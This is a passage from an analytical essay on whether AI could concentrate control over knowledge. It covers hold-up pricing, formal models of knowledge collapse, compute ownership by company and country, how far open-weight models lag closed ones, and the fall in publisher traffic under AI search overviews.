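
With one rival that doesn't collude, the price can rise by only $10,000. If the two companies agree to raise prices together, that protection disappears, but the open-weight model still limits them to $50,000 because neither can withdraw it. This assumes that the open-weight model is just as good. If its answers were worth $70,000 a year less to the hospital, the limit would be $120,000, so the limit depends heavily on how far open-weight models lag behind.

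Hédoin accepts that competition should limit hold-up, but doubts that it will do so fully, because there are few suppliers, their products are becoming more specialised, and switching is likely to be costly. He adds that users have no substitute for AI products and cannot make their own, but this overlooks the models they can download. A hospital that foresees hold-up can also sign a long-term contract or keep one of its librarians.

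The hospital still has access in every row of the table. If a poorer hospital can pay only $15,000, the company earns more by offering a discount than by losing the customer, provided the answers cost less than that to produce. OpenEvidence's free access for clinicians in Rwanda shows that suppliers can treat poorer users differently. Hold-up becomes exclusion when some users cannot cover the cost of the compute, or when the company cannot offer them a low price without everyone else claiming it too.

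So far, prices are consistent with the first stage of hold-up, but also with ordinary competition. Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?* finds that suppliers seem to be putting growth ahead of short-term profit, and that the cost of GPT-4-class capability fell by around 90% in its first 16 months. Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis's *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* puts the total fall in the price of a given level of intelligence at roughly a thousandfold. Bay Area Science's abstract for a talk on this research, also titled *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, adds that average prices weighted by use have stayed fairly flat, presumably because customers keep moving to newer models. Staying near the frontier has therefore not become much cheaper.

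The evidence on switching is also mixed. Fradkin (2025) found in *Demand for LLMs* that apps on OpenRouter, a marketplace for language models, commonly use several models at once. But in an earlier version of their paper, which also used data from Microsoft's cloud service, Demirer and colleagues found that most firms concentrate on a single model. They also found that open-source models cost about 90% less than closed ones of the same measured intelligence. Yet open-source models account for less than 30% of the tokens people use, according to a passage from the paper quoted in whoisnnamdi's *Tokens Aren't Fungible*. Buyers who pay ten times as much for closed models evidently don't consider the cheaper ones equivalent, so the $50,000 limit in the example may be optimistic. Because OpenRouter makes switching easy, its customers are probably less locked in than most.

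### When a company gains by refusing

A supplier does have a reason to turn a customer away if the customer is also a competitor. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) models a dominant AI company that sells access to its model and also runs its own services on top of it. If such a company launched a medical service, it could give rival medical services slower responses or worse terms without changing its prices, and doctors would gradually switch to its own product. Economists call this foreclosure. The analysis covers only a single dominant supplier. In April 2026, three major suppliers were selling to businesses, and the case with several suppliers has not yet been worked out. Foreclosure directly harms other companies, but their users could also end up with fewer places to ask a question.

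*Beyond Private or Public* (2025) treats excludability as something a company chooses. Tighter control raises profit now but means fewer future users, fewer outside improvements to the company's technology, and a worse reputation. A rational company tightens control until the extra profit just equals the loss. If that is right, a company's openness while it is growing fast is poor evidence that it will stay open, because once it has won most of its possible users, it has less to lose by restricting them.

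### Peterson's model of cheap, narrow knowledge

Hold-up explains dependence through the choices of individual customers. A society might also lose knowledge even if no company raises its prices. *AI and the problem of knowledge collapse* (Peterson, 2025) models this as a choice between complete knowledge and a cheaper, narrower version. Language models tend to give typical answers, so they make well-known things easier to find than obscure ones.

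Peterson simulates 25 people over 100 rounds. He represents the truth as a bell-shaped curve, with common knowledge in the middle and rare knowledge in the two tails. In each round, a person can pay full price for a sample from the whole curve, which is like doing research in an archive. They can instead pay less for an AI sample, which comes only from the middle, or do nothing. The 100 most recent samples make up public knowledge.

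People earn more the further their sample moves public knowledge towards the truth. This gives them a reason to resist the narrowing, since rare knowledge becomes more valuable as others neglect it. But they can judge each source's value only from earlier rounds, and they revise their opinions slowly. Every ten rounds a new generation arrives and assumes that existing public knowledge is all there is.

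Peterson measures the gap between public knowledge and the truth on a scale from 0, where the curves are identical, to 1, where they don't overlap:

| Price of the AI sample | Distance from the truth after nine generations |
|---|---|
| Same as a full sample | 0.09 |
| 20% cheaper | 0.22 |
| 50% cheaper | 0.40 |

He reports that the 20% discount leaves public knowledge 2.3 times further from the truth. He gives a figure of 3.2 times for the 50% discount, although 0.40 is more than four times 0.09.

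These results depend heavily on how much the AI leaves out. In the main version, it omits everything more than 0.75 standard deviations from the average, which for this curve is roughly two-fifths of all knowledge. When it omits only knowledge beyond two standard deviations, or about 5%, the harm is minimal. Without generations in the model, the tails get thinner but then stop shrinking, because the collapse continues only if people forget that there was ever more to find. Faster learning also reduces the harm, because people notice sooner that the archive is worth the money.

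Peterson also ran a small test on two real models, Phi-2 and Llama 2, asking each a hundred times to list twenty languages. They mentioned Italian 508 times and a sign language once, although about as many people use sign languages as speak Italian. Both models were small even in 2024, and one that can search the literature should omit less. Peterson calls the curve a metaphor, so the figure of 2.3 is not a forecast for any actual society.

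The archive in this model stays open to everyone, but people stop using it because it seems too expensive or not worth the trouble. The simulation therefore covers only dependence, and its most useful result for understanding exclusion is that a price cut can cause dependence.

### The 2026 model of knowledge collapse

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, reach a similar conclusion through a different mechanism. In their model, people stop learning because AI gives them excellent advice.

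The model divides knowledge into two kinds. General knowledge, such as how a disease works, is useful to everybody. Context-specific knowledge, such as a patient's symptoms, concerns one case. A good decision needs both. A doctor who works through a difficult case learns about the patient and also adds a little to general medical knowledge. But the doctor is rewarded almost entirely for helping the patient, so when an AI supplies the diagnosis, the doctor has little reason left to work through the case, and the general knowledge that effort would have produced is lost.

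The main equation describes how general knowledge changes from one period to the next:

X(next) = 1 / [Σ² + 1 / (X + λ × I × e)]

Here X is the stock of general knowledge, measured by how precisely people know the current state of the world. Each person's effort is e, I is the number of people who pool what they learn, and λ is how much each unit of effort adds. Σ² is how fast the world changes, as new diseases appear and old facts go out of date.

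Suppose Σ² is 0.1 and everyone's effort together adds 5 units each period. A stock of 5 then stays constant, because 5 plus 5 is 10, 1/10 plus 0.1 is 0.2, and 1 divided by 0.2 is 5. If people use AI and halve their contribution to 2.5, the stock falls to about 3.9 and stays there rather than collapsing.

A collapse requires feedback between general knowledge and personal effort. General knowledge makes effort more worthwhile. For example, learning a patient's symptoms is of little use to someone who knows no medicine. When the stock of general knowledge falls, effort becomes less rewarding, so people contribute less and the stock falls further. Whether it falls to zero depends on the elasticity of effort, which is how strongly people cut their effort when the reward for a little more of it falls. A 10% lower reward reduces effort by 10% if the elasticity is 1, and by about 34% if it is 4.

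The critical value in the basic model is four. Below four, any society with some general knowledge settles at a stable level of it, though more accurate AI lowers that level. Above four, there is a tipping point, and a society's general knowledge declines towards zero if it falls below that point. More accurate AI raises the tipping point, and past a certain accuracy general knowledge collapses in every society, however much it had at the start. People then have excellent personal advice but cannot use it, because Acemoglu and colleagues assume that context-specific knowledge is useless without general knowledge.

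An elasticity above four looks high. Most estimates of how much people change their working hours when their pay changes are well below one, although learning is a different activity. The critical elasticity can be lower in one extension, where people who cut their effort reduce their public contribution by a larger proportion, for instance because they stop writing up solutions before they stop solving problems. If a 1% cut in effort reduces the public contribution by 2%, the critical elasticity falls to two.

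The most welcome result is that pooling knowledge across a larger or better-connected community always makes people better off and collapse less likely. This does not mean that everyone should rely on one AI. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues found that replacing specialised local systems with a single global one worsens learning about at least one aspect of the world. This is one of the few formal results linking concentration to the quality of what people know.

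Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a plain-language summary of the research, describes their other, less appealing remedy, a temporary moratorium on agentic AI, which acts or gives advice on a person's behalf, followed by a permanent cap on its accuracy. The moratorium would rebuild the stock of knowledge, and the cap would preserve people's incentive to learn. But the cap would deliberately withhold good answers from the public, and anyone who secretly kept an uncapped system would have an advantage. A policy meant to prevent knowledge collapse could therefore add to exclusion risk by dividing people into insiders and outsiders.

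### What the critics say nobody has measured

Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, think that the model identifies a real problem but that readers have treated its conditional result as a firm prediction. Their most important objection is that the result depends entirely on the elasticity of effort, which the original paper does not measure. They also doubt that a single elasticity could describe a whole society. Doctors, lawyers and engineers keep learning because of licences, liability and reputation, while people in unsupervised work may stop once the machine is good enough.

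They propose to measure the response by comparing teams or firms that receive AI at different times, counting their public contributions before and after. They admit that this would show only how visible contributions change in the short run, while collapse depends on long-run effort. A future study would also have to fix a mismatch in definitions. Kallel and El Louadi define elasticity as the response of effort to AI accuracy, whereas the critical value of four refers to the response of effort to its own reward. A measured elasticity of, say, three on their definition would therefore not show whether a society was above or below the threshold.

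The existing evidence is inconclusive. Falling activity on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, and falling use of Wikipedia both fit the theory, but people may be doing the same reasoning in private chats. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, adds that the model's cohorts are identical and never overlap, so no older generation teaches the younger one. In real societies older people do teach younger ones, which should slow any collapse and might prevent it.

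### AI that adds to general knowledge

The basic model assumes that AI contributes no general knowledge. Kallel and El Louadi call this the model's most vulnerable assumption, and cite AlphaFold, whose predictions of protein structures are available to every biologist. The assumption is now false in mathematics, where theorems are among the most general kinds of knowledge. AI systems proved many new theorems in 2026, including answers to long-standing open problems.

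In the original paper, Acemoglu and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They say their assumption suits fields where checking is slow or costly, but accept that AI can produce new knowledge in fields such as formal proof, where a computer can check each step. One extension of their model therefore adds a fixed amount of AI-made knowledge in every period. General knowledge then never falls to zero, although more accurate personal advice still reduces it. In the numerical example, an AI that added 2.5 units would exactly replace the effort people had withdrawn.

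The main disagreement is over whether AI's own contribution to general knowledge is fixed. In that extension, the contribution stays the same while AI's advice improves. Kallel and El Louadi let it grow as the AI gets better, and general knowledge can then rise with accuracy. The mathematics of 2026 supports them in that field, since the progress that made AI a better adviser also made it better at proving theorems. It is weaker evidence about nursing or farming, where testing an idea may take years and no program can certify the answer. Stone Center maintains that public knowledge will still erode unless AI's own contribution is very strong, which is a reasonable position for fields where programs can't check the answers.

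For exclusion, who gets to see the new knowledge matters at least as much. The extension assumes that everyone can observe what the AI finds. A published proof meets that condition, and anyone can use the theorem, including people who could never follow the argument. If a company keeps its AI's discoveries secret, they add nothing to everyone else's stock of knowledge, however capable the AI is. The public would then lose the knowledge that people used to produce through their own effort, with nothing to replace it, while the company's own stock of knowledge kept growing.

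### Carvalho's route from AGI to exclusion

*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) brings owners and governments back into the analysis. The essay has no equations, but it covers more of the path to exclusion than any of the formal models. Carvalho describes this path as a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but extreme outcome. It begins with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that performs as well as any human across a wide range of cognitive tasks.

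His account of concentration depends on AGI remaining so expensive, and so reliant on secret methods, that few can build it. Governments that want economic growth and fear losing to China then exempt AI companies from rules on land, energy and data. They finance the companies, guard their models and limit competition among them. With cheap capital and state protection, the companies buy up suppliers and customers, and use hold-up to take the profits of firms they don't buy. A few organisations in the United States and China end up controlling most of the world's cognitive work.

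Those organisations could then deny access to coerce or punish others. Cutting a country off from AI would be like a general strike, since AI would be doing much of the work there. They could also punish a particular company or critic more discreetly by handicapping its AI agents, and the victim might never be able to prove it. The motive differs from that in the hold-up problem because the holder wants obedience more than revenue.

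Carvalho's other main argument applies even if the AI industry is not concentrated. He argues that elites paid for schools and hospitals partly because they needed healthy, educated workers and partly because they feared unrest. If machines do the work and AI surveillance suppresses protest, both reasons disappear. Public goods could then become club goods, shared only within elite circles, and he warns that there is "no guarantee that scientific knowledge will remain a public good".

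He also expects people to learn less. A student who hears that AI now beats 85% of programmers may decide not to study programming. The AI may then beat 95% of the next group without having improved. As in Acemoglu and colleagues' model, people put in less effort because the AI is good, but here their loss of skill also makes it easier for employers to do without them.

Carvalho, writing just after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a cheap and capable open model, also takes seriously the opposite possibility, that small organisations could run AGI on their own computers. Nobody could then threaten to cut them off, and every country could have its own system. Even then, he thinks, power could collect in the companies that sell applications, or governments could cite security to restrict who may run AGI. He proposes competition policy that targets economic control as well as consumer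 prices, national AI systems outside the US, and choosing some legislators by lot.

The argument about elites explains why people who no longer need workers might well neglect schools, but not why they would stop others from reading. One generous or careless member of the club could also give everyone access by sharing copies. Carvalho observes that no US government could easily abolish Social Security, the public pension system. Most of its recipients no longer work, so voters evidently have some power that doesn't depend on their labour, at least while elections still matter.

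The economist Cecilia Rikap offers a less extreme account of concentration. She uses the term "intellectual monopoly" to describe how a few large digital companies have gained control of data, information and digital infrastructure. For example, cloud credits let smaller innovators use the computers of Google, Microsoft or Amazon free or at a discount, but leave them dependent on those companies. This resembles the cheap first years of the hold-up problem, except that the customers also produce new knowledge. Rikap's account does not depend on AGI, and it helps to explain how concentration and dependence can grow together. It does not by itself show that the companies will deny the public what they know.

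### Which steps each model explains

| | Concentration | Dependence | Denial | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hédoin's hold-up | Assumes few suppliers | Explains it by low early prices | Explains high prices, and exclusion only of those who cannot pay | Assumes that switching stays costly |
| *The Inference Bottleneck* | Assumes one dominant supplier | Assumes it | Explains it for rival companies | Not covered |
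| Peterson | Not covered | Explains it by cheap, narrow AI | Not covered | Explains it if new generations forget what is missing |
| Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar | Not covered | Explains it by lost incentives to learn | Not covered | Explains it if effort is elastic enough |
| Carvalho | Explains it if AGI stays expensive | Explains it by hold-up and lost skills | Explains it as a means of coercion | Explains it if elites no longer need other people |
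| Rikap | Explains it by control of data and infrastructure | Explains it for smaller innovators | Not covered | Not covered |

The two knowledge-collapse models have no owner who could refuse anyone access, and the two models with such an owner assume that the supplier is already dominant. Nobody has yet formally combined the two kinds of model, but the hospital example shows how they would fit together. Rebuilding the library there cost $300,000. If every other hospital had also let its librarians go and the journals had closed for lack of readers, the hospital would have no librarians to hire or journals to subscribe to, and the AI company could charge far more than $160,000. A downloadable AI model of similar quality would still hold the price down.

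## Measurements of how concentrated AI is

In most economic models where an owner can refuse access, researchers simply assume that there are few suppliers. How accurate that assumption is depends on the layer of the AI industry. Developers need chips to train and run AI models, and people use those models through assistants such as ChatGPT. A company can dominate one of these layers and be a minor customer in another.

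### Who owns the chips

Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to *Geopolitics of AI* by the research organisation Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Google alone held roughly 25% and all Chinese companies together held just over 5%.

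These figures are estimates because nobody publishes a register of AI chips. *AI Chip Owners*, by Epoch AI, starts with chip makers' sales and divides them among buyers using company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports. To compare different chips, it converts them into the number of H100s, a standard Nvidia chip, that could perform the same number of operations. Many of the inputs are uncertain, so it repeats the calculation with different plausible values and reports the median.

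The figures measure who owns AI chips but give little information about who uses them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute, Anthropic mostly from Google and Amazon, which also develop their own models. The figures also omit chips smuggled into China. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total. Including them would raise China's share only from 5% to 7% or 8%.

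Newcomers have trouble catching up because the world's total compute keeps growing. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the amount of compute added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, a company that bought 10% of the world's new compute one year and the same quantity the next would get only 4% of the new compute in the second year.

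### Which countries host them

Since 2022, 72% of new AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Bogaart and colleagues. Epoch AI calculated these shares from customs records, which are unusually informative because Taiwan packages nearly all advanced AI chips. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news article (何, 2026), reports that the American share reached 78% in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the chips by number, but many of them are less powerful.

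*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), an older count that used a different method, gave a similar figure for the United States. It put 75% of AI supercomputer performance there and 15% in China, though its list covered only 10–20% of the world total. The figures for China are the least reliable in all this work. The Federal Reserve (2026), which used Epoch AI's data on large computing clusters, treats them as lower bounds because so little about China's systems is public.

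AI compute is much less concentrated by site than by owner. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that the 60-odd largest AI data centres, some still under construction, amount to about 27% of the world's deployed AI compute. Three of them are in China.

People who can't buy chips have to rent them. In *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Vili Lehdonvirta of the Oxford Internet Institute and his colleagues Wú and Hawkins mapped where that is possible. In October 2023, they used the websites and customer interfaces of six large cloud companies, three American and three Chinese, to list every "cloud region", or local cluster of data centres, and the Nvidia chips customers could rent there. They found 187 regions in 39 countries, and 101 of those regions, in 30 countries, had AI chips.

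China had 27 of those 101 regions and the United States had 22, together nearly as many as the rest of the world combined. Countries differed more in the quality of their chips than in their number of regions. Nine regions offered the H100, then the newest chip, eight in the United States and one in the Netherlands. Thirteen countries had nothing newer than a chip from 2017. They included South Africa, the only African country on the list, and all five Latin American countries that had any AI chips.

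Lehdonvirta and colleagues sort countries into three groups. The Compute North has chips good enough to train models, the Compute South has chips better suited to running existing models, and the Compute Deserts, which include most countries, have neither. The census does not show how many chips each region had, and it left out chips that cloud companies design for themselves, such as Google's. Ten experts the researchers interviewed generally agreed that American regions probably had more chips of any given type, so a fuller count would probably widen the gap.

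The team's update, *人工智能计算主权* ("AI compute sovereignty"), covers nine cloud companies with about 70% of the world market. The researchers found 225 cloud regions, of which 132 in 33 countries had AI chips, and 24 of those countries could train models, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. The count of countries rose by only three, even though the researchers had added three companies. They also asked who owns the data centres and supplies the chips, because a data centre in one country may belong to an American company and run on American chips.

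People in a Compute Desert can still use a chatbot over the internet. Local compute becomes important if a foreign supplier withdraws and they want to run a downloaded model instead.

### Frontier models

The United States and China now account for nearly all the compute used to train the notable models in Epoch AI's database, according to Poleg, who added up the figures. The total leaves out models whose training compute nobody has estimated. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Chesterman and Loy, 2026) describes a related shift of AI research from universities to private laboratories, which leaves outside scientists less able to check or reproduce the leading systems.

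The leading AI companies in the United States have similarly capable models. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in late October 2026, the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI both scored 169 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number, and Google's best scored 166. Anthropic moved ahead in November with a score of 174. Scores this close are hard to reconcile with the idea that one company already controls the best AI, though a small lead could still grow.

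### The assistants people use

The most important figure for judging dependence would be each company's share of the questions people ask AI. It is also the hardest to get, because companies don't publish comparable numbers. OpenAI has usually reported weekly users and Google monthly ones. Google also puts AI answers into its search results, where people may see them without choosing to use an assistant.

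The choice of unit can change which AI assistant ranks first. Suppose one assistant has 800 users who each ask one question a week, and another has 200 users who each ask twelve. The first has 80% of the users, but the second has 75% of the questions. Counting website visits would give a third set of shares, and it would miss people who use apps.

Token counts have a clearer method, but they mainly describe software developers. Demirer and colleagues found that open-source models account for less than 30% of tokens, but their data came from a marketplace and a business cloud service, so it can't show which assistants people such as schoolteachers use. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) argues that the big technology companies are using their existing market power to become gatekeepers again in AI. That is plausible for a company that already controls search, but we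 would need market shares for assistants to see how well it is working.

### How far behind open-weight models are

The main evidence against a knowledge monopoly is that anyone can download a model nearly as good as the best ones on sale. Researchers usually measure the gap in months. They take the best open-weight model's score on a test, find when a closed model first reached that score, and count the time since then.

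Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag of open-weight models on 3 December using an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days before that date. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it will grow by a day each day until somebody publishes a better open-weight model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

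This method only measures how long open models took to match earlier closed models. The best closed model in Raschka's comparison, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368, and nobody knows how long an open model will take to match that. In *Prediction*, Dborin used the same kind of chart to forecast that an open model would reach the frontier on 3 December 2026, but on that day Raschka found a gap of three months.

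Other tests show longer lags. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by Epoch AI in October, reports that the best open-weight model is six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. That model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, between OpenAI models from March (157) and April (162). The leading models had meanwhile reached 171. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of these scores are based on only a few tests. The UK's AI Security Institute ran its own tests for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

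Epoch AI found that open-weight models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026 across many kinds of task. In October 2025, it had found a lag of about three months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists a lag of about seven months on a test of understanding furniture assembly from photographs. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) compared models by the length of the tasks they can complete. *How far behind are open models?* separated tests by whether their questions are public or secret.

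| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, best open model in December 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of task | 4.4 months |
| AISI | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| Barry | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI | Furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4–6 months |
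| *How far behind are open models?* | Secret tests | 8–10 months |

The last two rows suggest that public tests make open models look better than they are. Their developers may have trained on similar questions, or chosen what to improve based on widely reported tests. A user's unusual problem is more like the questions in the secret tests.

The estimated lag of open models depends heavily on the method, even for the same model. Raschka puts Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from July 2024, only 71 days behind the release of OpenAI's GPT-4o. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up*, which averages several tests from each period, finds that no open model matched GPT-4o until December 2024, about seven months after its release. I would not put much weight on any single figure, but recent estimates nearly all fall between three and ten months. *What comes next with open models*, from the open AI newsletter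 Interconnects, gives a longer historical range of 6 to 18 months.

### What a lag in months leaves out

All of these comparisons measure from the date a closed model becomes available outside the company. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If Anthropic had used Claude Fable 5.1 internally for three months before releasing it, Kimi K3.1 Pro would really have been six months behind when Raschka measured it. Such a delay matters little to ordinary users, who couldn't have used the private model anyway, but it matters a lot for exclusion because, as Howard argued, insiders can use the model they keep to build the next one.

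The lag also doesn't account for the cost of running the model. Franzen (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that Kimi K3.1 Pro has three trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the model takes up 3,000 gigabytes. An H100 GPU usually has 80 gigabytes of memory, so running the model takes at least 38 of them. Compressing each parameter to half a byte would reduce this to 19. A university or hospital group might afford that, but a village clinic could not.

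Most people will therefore rent even an open-weight model. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) gives Moonshot's own price as $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, half the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 but the same as one of OpenAI's models. The advantage of open weights is that other companies can rent out the model too. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that within three days of launching the previous version, Kimi K3, in July, Moonshot ran out of compute and stopped taking new subscribers. Publishing the weights would let anyone with spare chips serve the customers Moonshot had turned away.

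Smith, Patel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* that this still leaves influence with those who have the chips. Smaller models offer a partial way round this. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip matched the best models of a year earlier or less. A clinic with one good computer might then be only about a year behind.

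The supply of new open models depends heavily on a few Chinese companies. If Moonshot, Z.ai and their Chinese rivals had never published anything, the best open model on 3 December would have been Ergo, and the lag would have been six months instead of three. If they stopped now, people would keep the existing models, but the lag would grow. Epoch AI estimates that the six leading Chinese developers together have only about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, and financial pressure may lead them to charge for models they would once have given away. The Chinese government, which drafted export controls on AI technology in October 2026, could also change its mind about open releases.

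### Is "monopoly" the right word?

AI is not a monopoly in the economic sense, because it has more than one seller. Competition regulators often measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding the results, so a pure monopoly scores 10,000. If Google owns 25% of AI compute and the other four large American owners split their 46% equally, the five contribute about 1,150. A less equal split would raise the figure, and the remaining owners add a little. Under the guidelines that US regulators issued in 2023, a market is highly concentrated above 1,800. AI compute is not exactly a market, since some owners rent out their chips and others don't, but by this measure its ownership is only moderately concentrated among companies.

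The same calculation for countries gives a very different score, about 5,300, because 72% of new compute since 2022 is in the United States and 10% is in China. Most of the world's AI compute is within one government's borders, although no company has anything close to a monopolist's share.

*To Unleash AI Innovation, Stop Model Providers from Picking the Winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026) uses the word "oligopolists", which fits better than "monopolists". An oligopoly is a market with a few sellers, who may compete fiercely or hardly at all. The economics writer Noah Smith takes the competitive view in *The AI Bust Scenario That No One Is Talking About*, which compares AI to airlines in a scenario where markets are "contestable", meaning that new rivals can enter whenever prices get too high. Airlines are useful to millions of people but expensive to run, and they have often made very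 little money. Companies in that position can't afford to turn away paying customers.

AI companies may be less independent than airlines. *AI poses a new antitrust problem*, a Financial Times opinion piece by a former US competition official, argues that cloud companies are using their stakes in AI developers to steer the industry in ways that benefit their own infrastructure. A cloud company that rents chips to a rival and owns part of it gains when the rival does well, but it also has a say in how much the rival can grow.

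Competition protects people when one company refuses to serve them for its own reasons. A US doctor refused by OpenEvidence could use OpenAI's free tool instead. Competition protects people much less when all the companies have the same reason to refuse. An American export rule would bind Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at the same time, and all three might independently decide that a model was too dangerous to sell or that a poor country was not worth serving. Open-weight models help in these cases because someone outside the group has already given permission to use them.

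"Monopoly" is roughly right in Innis's sense, in which a whole class of people can hold one. Egypt had many scribes, and a farmer who disliked one could presumably find another, but he still needed a scribe. AI differs in that people can now download a model that is only a few months behind the newest ones. AI is concentrated at the level of chips and countries, but much less so at the level of models.

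### What would make a short lag last

A four-month lag matters little if the technology improves slowly. But if AI starts to speed up AI research, four months would bring much more progress, and the lag could matter a great deal.

Mozilla estimates that the length of the tasks that the best closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months. At that pace, a lag of 4.4 months means that closed models can handle tasks roughly 1.74 times as long as open models can. If automated AI researchers cut the doubling time to 1.1 months and the lag stayed the same, closed models could handle tasks roughly 16 times as long, and outsiders would be shut out of most of what the best models could do.

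It is unclear whether this has begun. Claude Fable 5.2 scored higher on Epoch AI's index than expected from the recent trend, but Bogaart and colleagues caution that this is one data point. Secrecy would widen the gap, and a company might keep a model that good at research to itself if it could earn more by using it than by selling it.

User data could have a similar effect. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed laboratories could pull ahead by training continually on feedback from their users, which publishers of downloadable models mostly don't see. It also suggests that the long-run outcome depends more on economics than on ability, because only revenue pays for the next model.

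Several developments work against concentration. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that prices for a given level of AI performance are falling faster than those of any other transformative technology in history, which makes it cheap to match last year's best models. Companies short of chips, such as Moonshot, have a commercial reason to publish their models' weights and let others host them. Mozilla, which has long campaigned for open software, finds that the length of task open models can complete is doubling every 3.9 months, faster than for closed models. If both trends held, open models would catch up, though Dborin's forecast is a reason not to trust such extrapolations very far. A major American laboratory also returned to releasing open weights in the summer of 2026, and the US government considered banning open weights but decided against it.

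A financial crash could increase concentration even if the technology did not. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, compares AI to the railways and warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026) that a bust could let the dominant companies absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. American railways consolidated after the Panic of 1873, and by the early 1900s seven financial groups controlled two-thirds of the track (Princeton CITP, *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*).

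The argument works because some companies could survive a bust much more easily than others. Google and Microsoft have income from other large businesses, and AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* argues that such companies' wealth lets them absorb short-term losses and come out ahead. A developer that rents its chips and depends on investors could run out of money in a year, and the company renting it the chips would be an obvious buyer. A bust might also make computing cheap for a while, as bankrupt owners sold their chips, but outsiders would have to act quickly because chips go out of date far sooner than rails.

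Open-weight models are the only asset discussed here that a buyer could not take over completely. If Moonshot failed, its new owner could stop publishing models, but Kimi K3.1 Pro would still be on other people's machines. Princeton CITP suggests that others could build on such models after a bust.

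## Studies of the open web and of the knowledge AI systems lack

Even people with a downloaded model need sources for newer facts, and so do the people who train the next model. Dependence, the second of the four steps, sets in when those sources decline.

Many writers suspect a loop that could bring this about:

1. People ask an AI assistant instead of visiting the websites that supplied the answer.
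2. The websites lose readers, and then the contributors or income that readers bring.
3. Publishers block the programs that collect text for AI companies, or sell those companies access.
4. The assistant becomes the easiest route to whatever knowledge is left, so more people use it.

Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, calls the end of this process the "dark commons". In *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us*, Stanger (2026) reports that Tang means a future in which answers no longer show their sources and the people behind those sources never see their readers. The evidence is good for the first link in the loop and gets weaker after that.

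### Fewer visits

Google's AI Overview is a generated answer that appears above the ordinary search results, with links to the pages it draws on. *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) reports a randomised experiment in which 1,065 Americans used a browser extension for two weeks. The extension hid every overview for one group and moved the other results up. A control group saw Google as usual.

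About 42% of searches triggered an overview. On those searches, people clicked an ordinary result 0.61 times per search when the extension hid the overview and 0.38 times when it did not, a fall of 38%. Agarwal and Sen, in *AI Summaries in Search and Their Impact on Publisher Traffic*, later put the fall at 39.8%. On searches without an overview, the two groups behaved alike, which is good evidence that the overviews caused the difference. People with overviews did not search more often to make up for the lost clicks, and they were no more satisfied with their searches.

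The links inside an AI overview do little to make up for the visits that websites lose. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) followed 900 Americans' browsing for a month and found that they clicked on a cited source in only about 1% of visits to pages with an overview. Chatbots also send fewer people to other websites than search does. *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay* (Liu, 2026) cites a finding by Shi and colleagues that 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions lead to another website, compared with 31.1% of Google queries.

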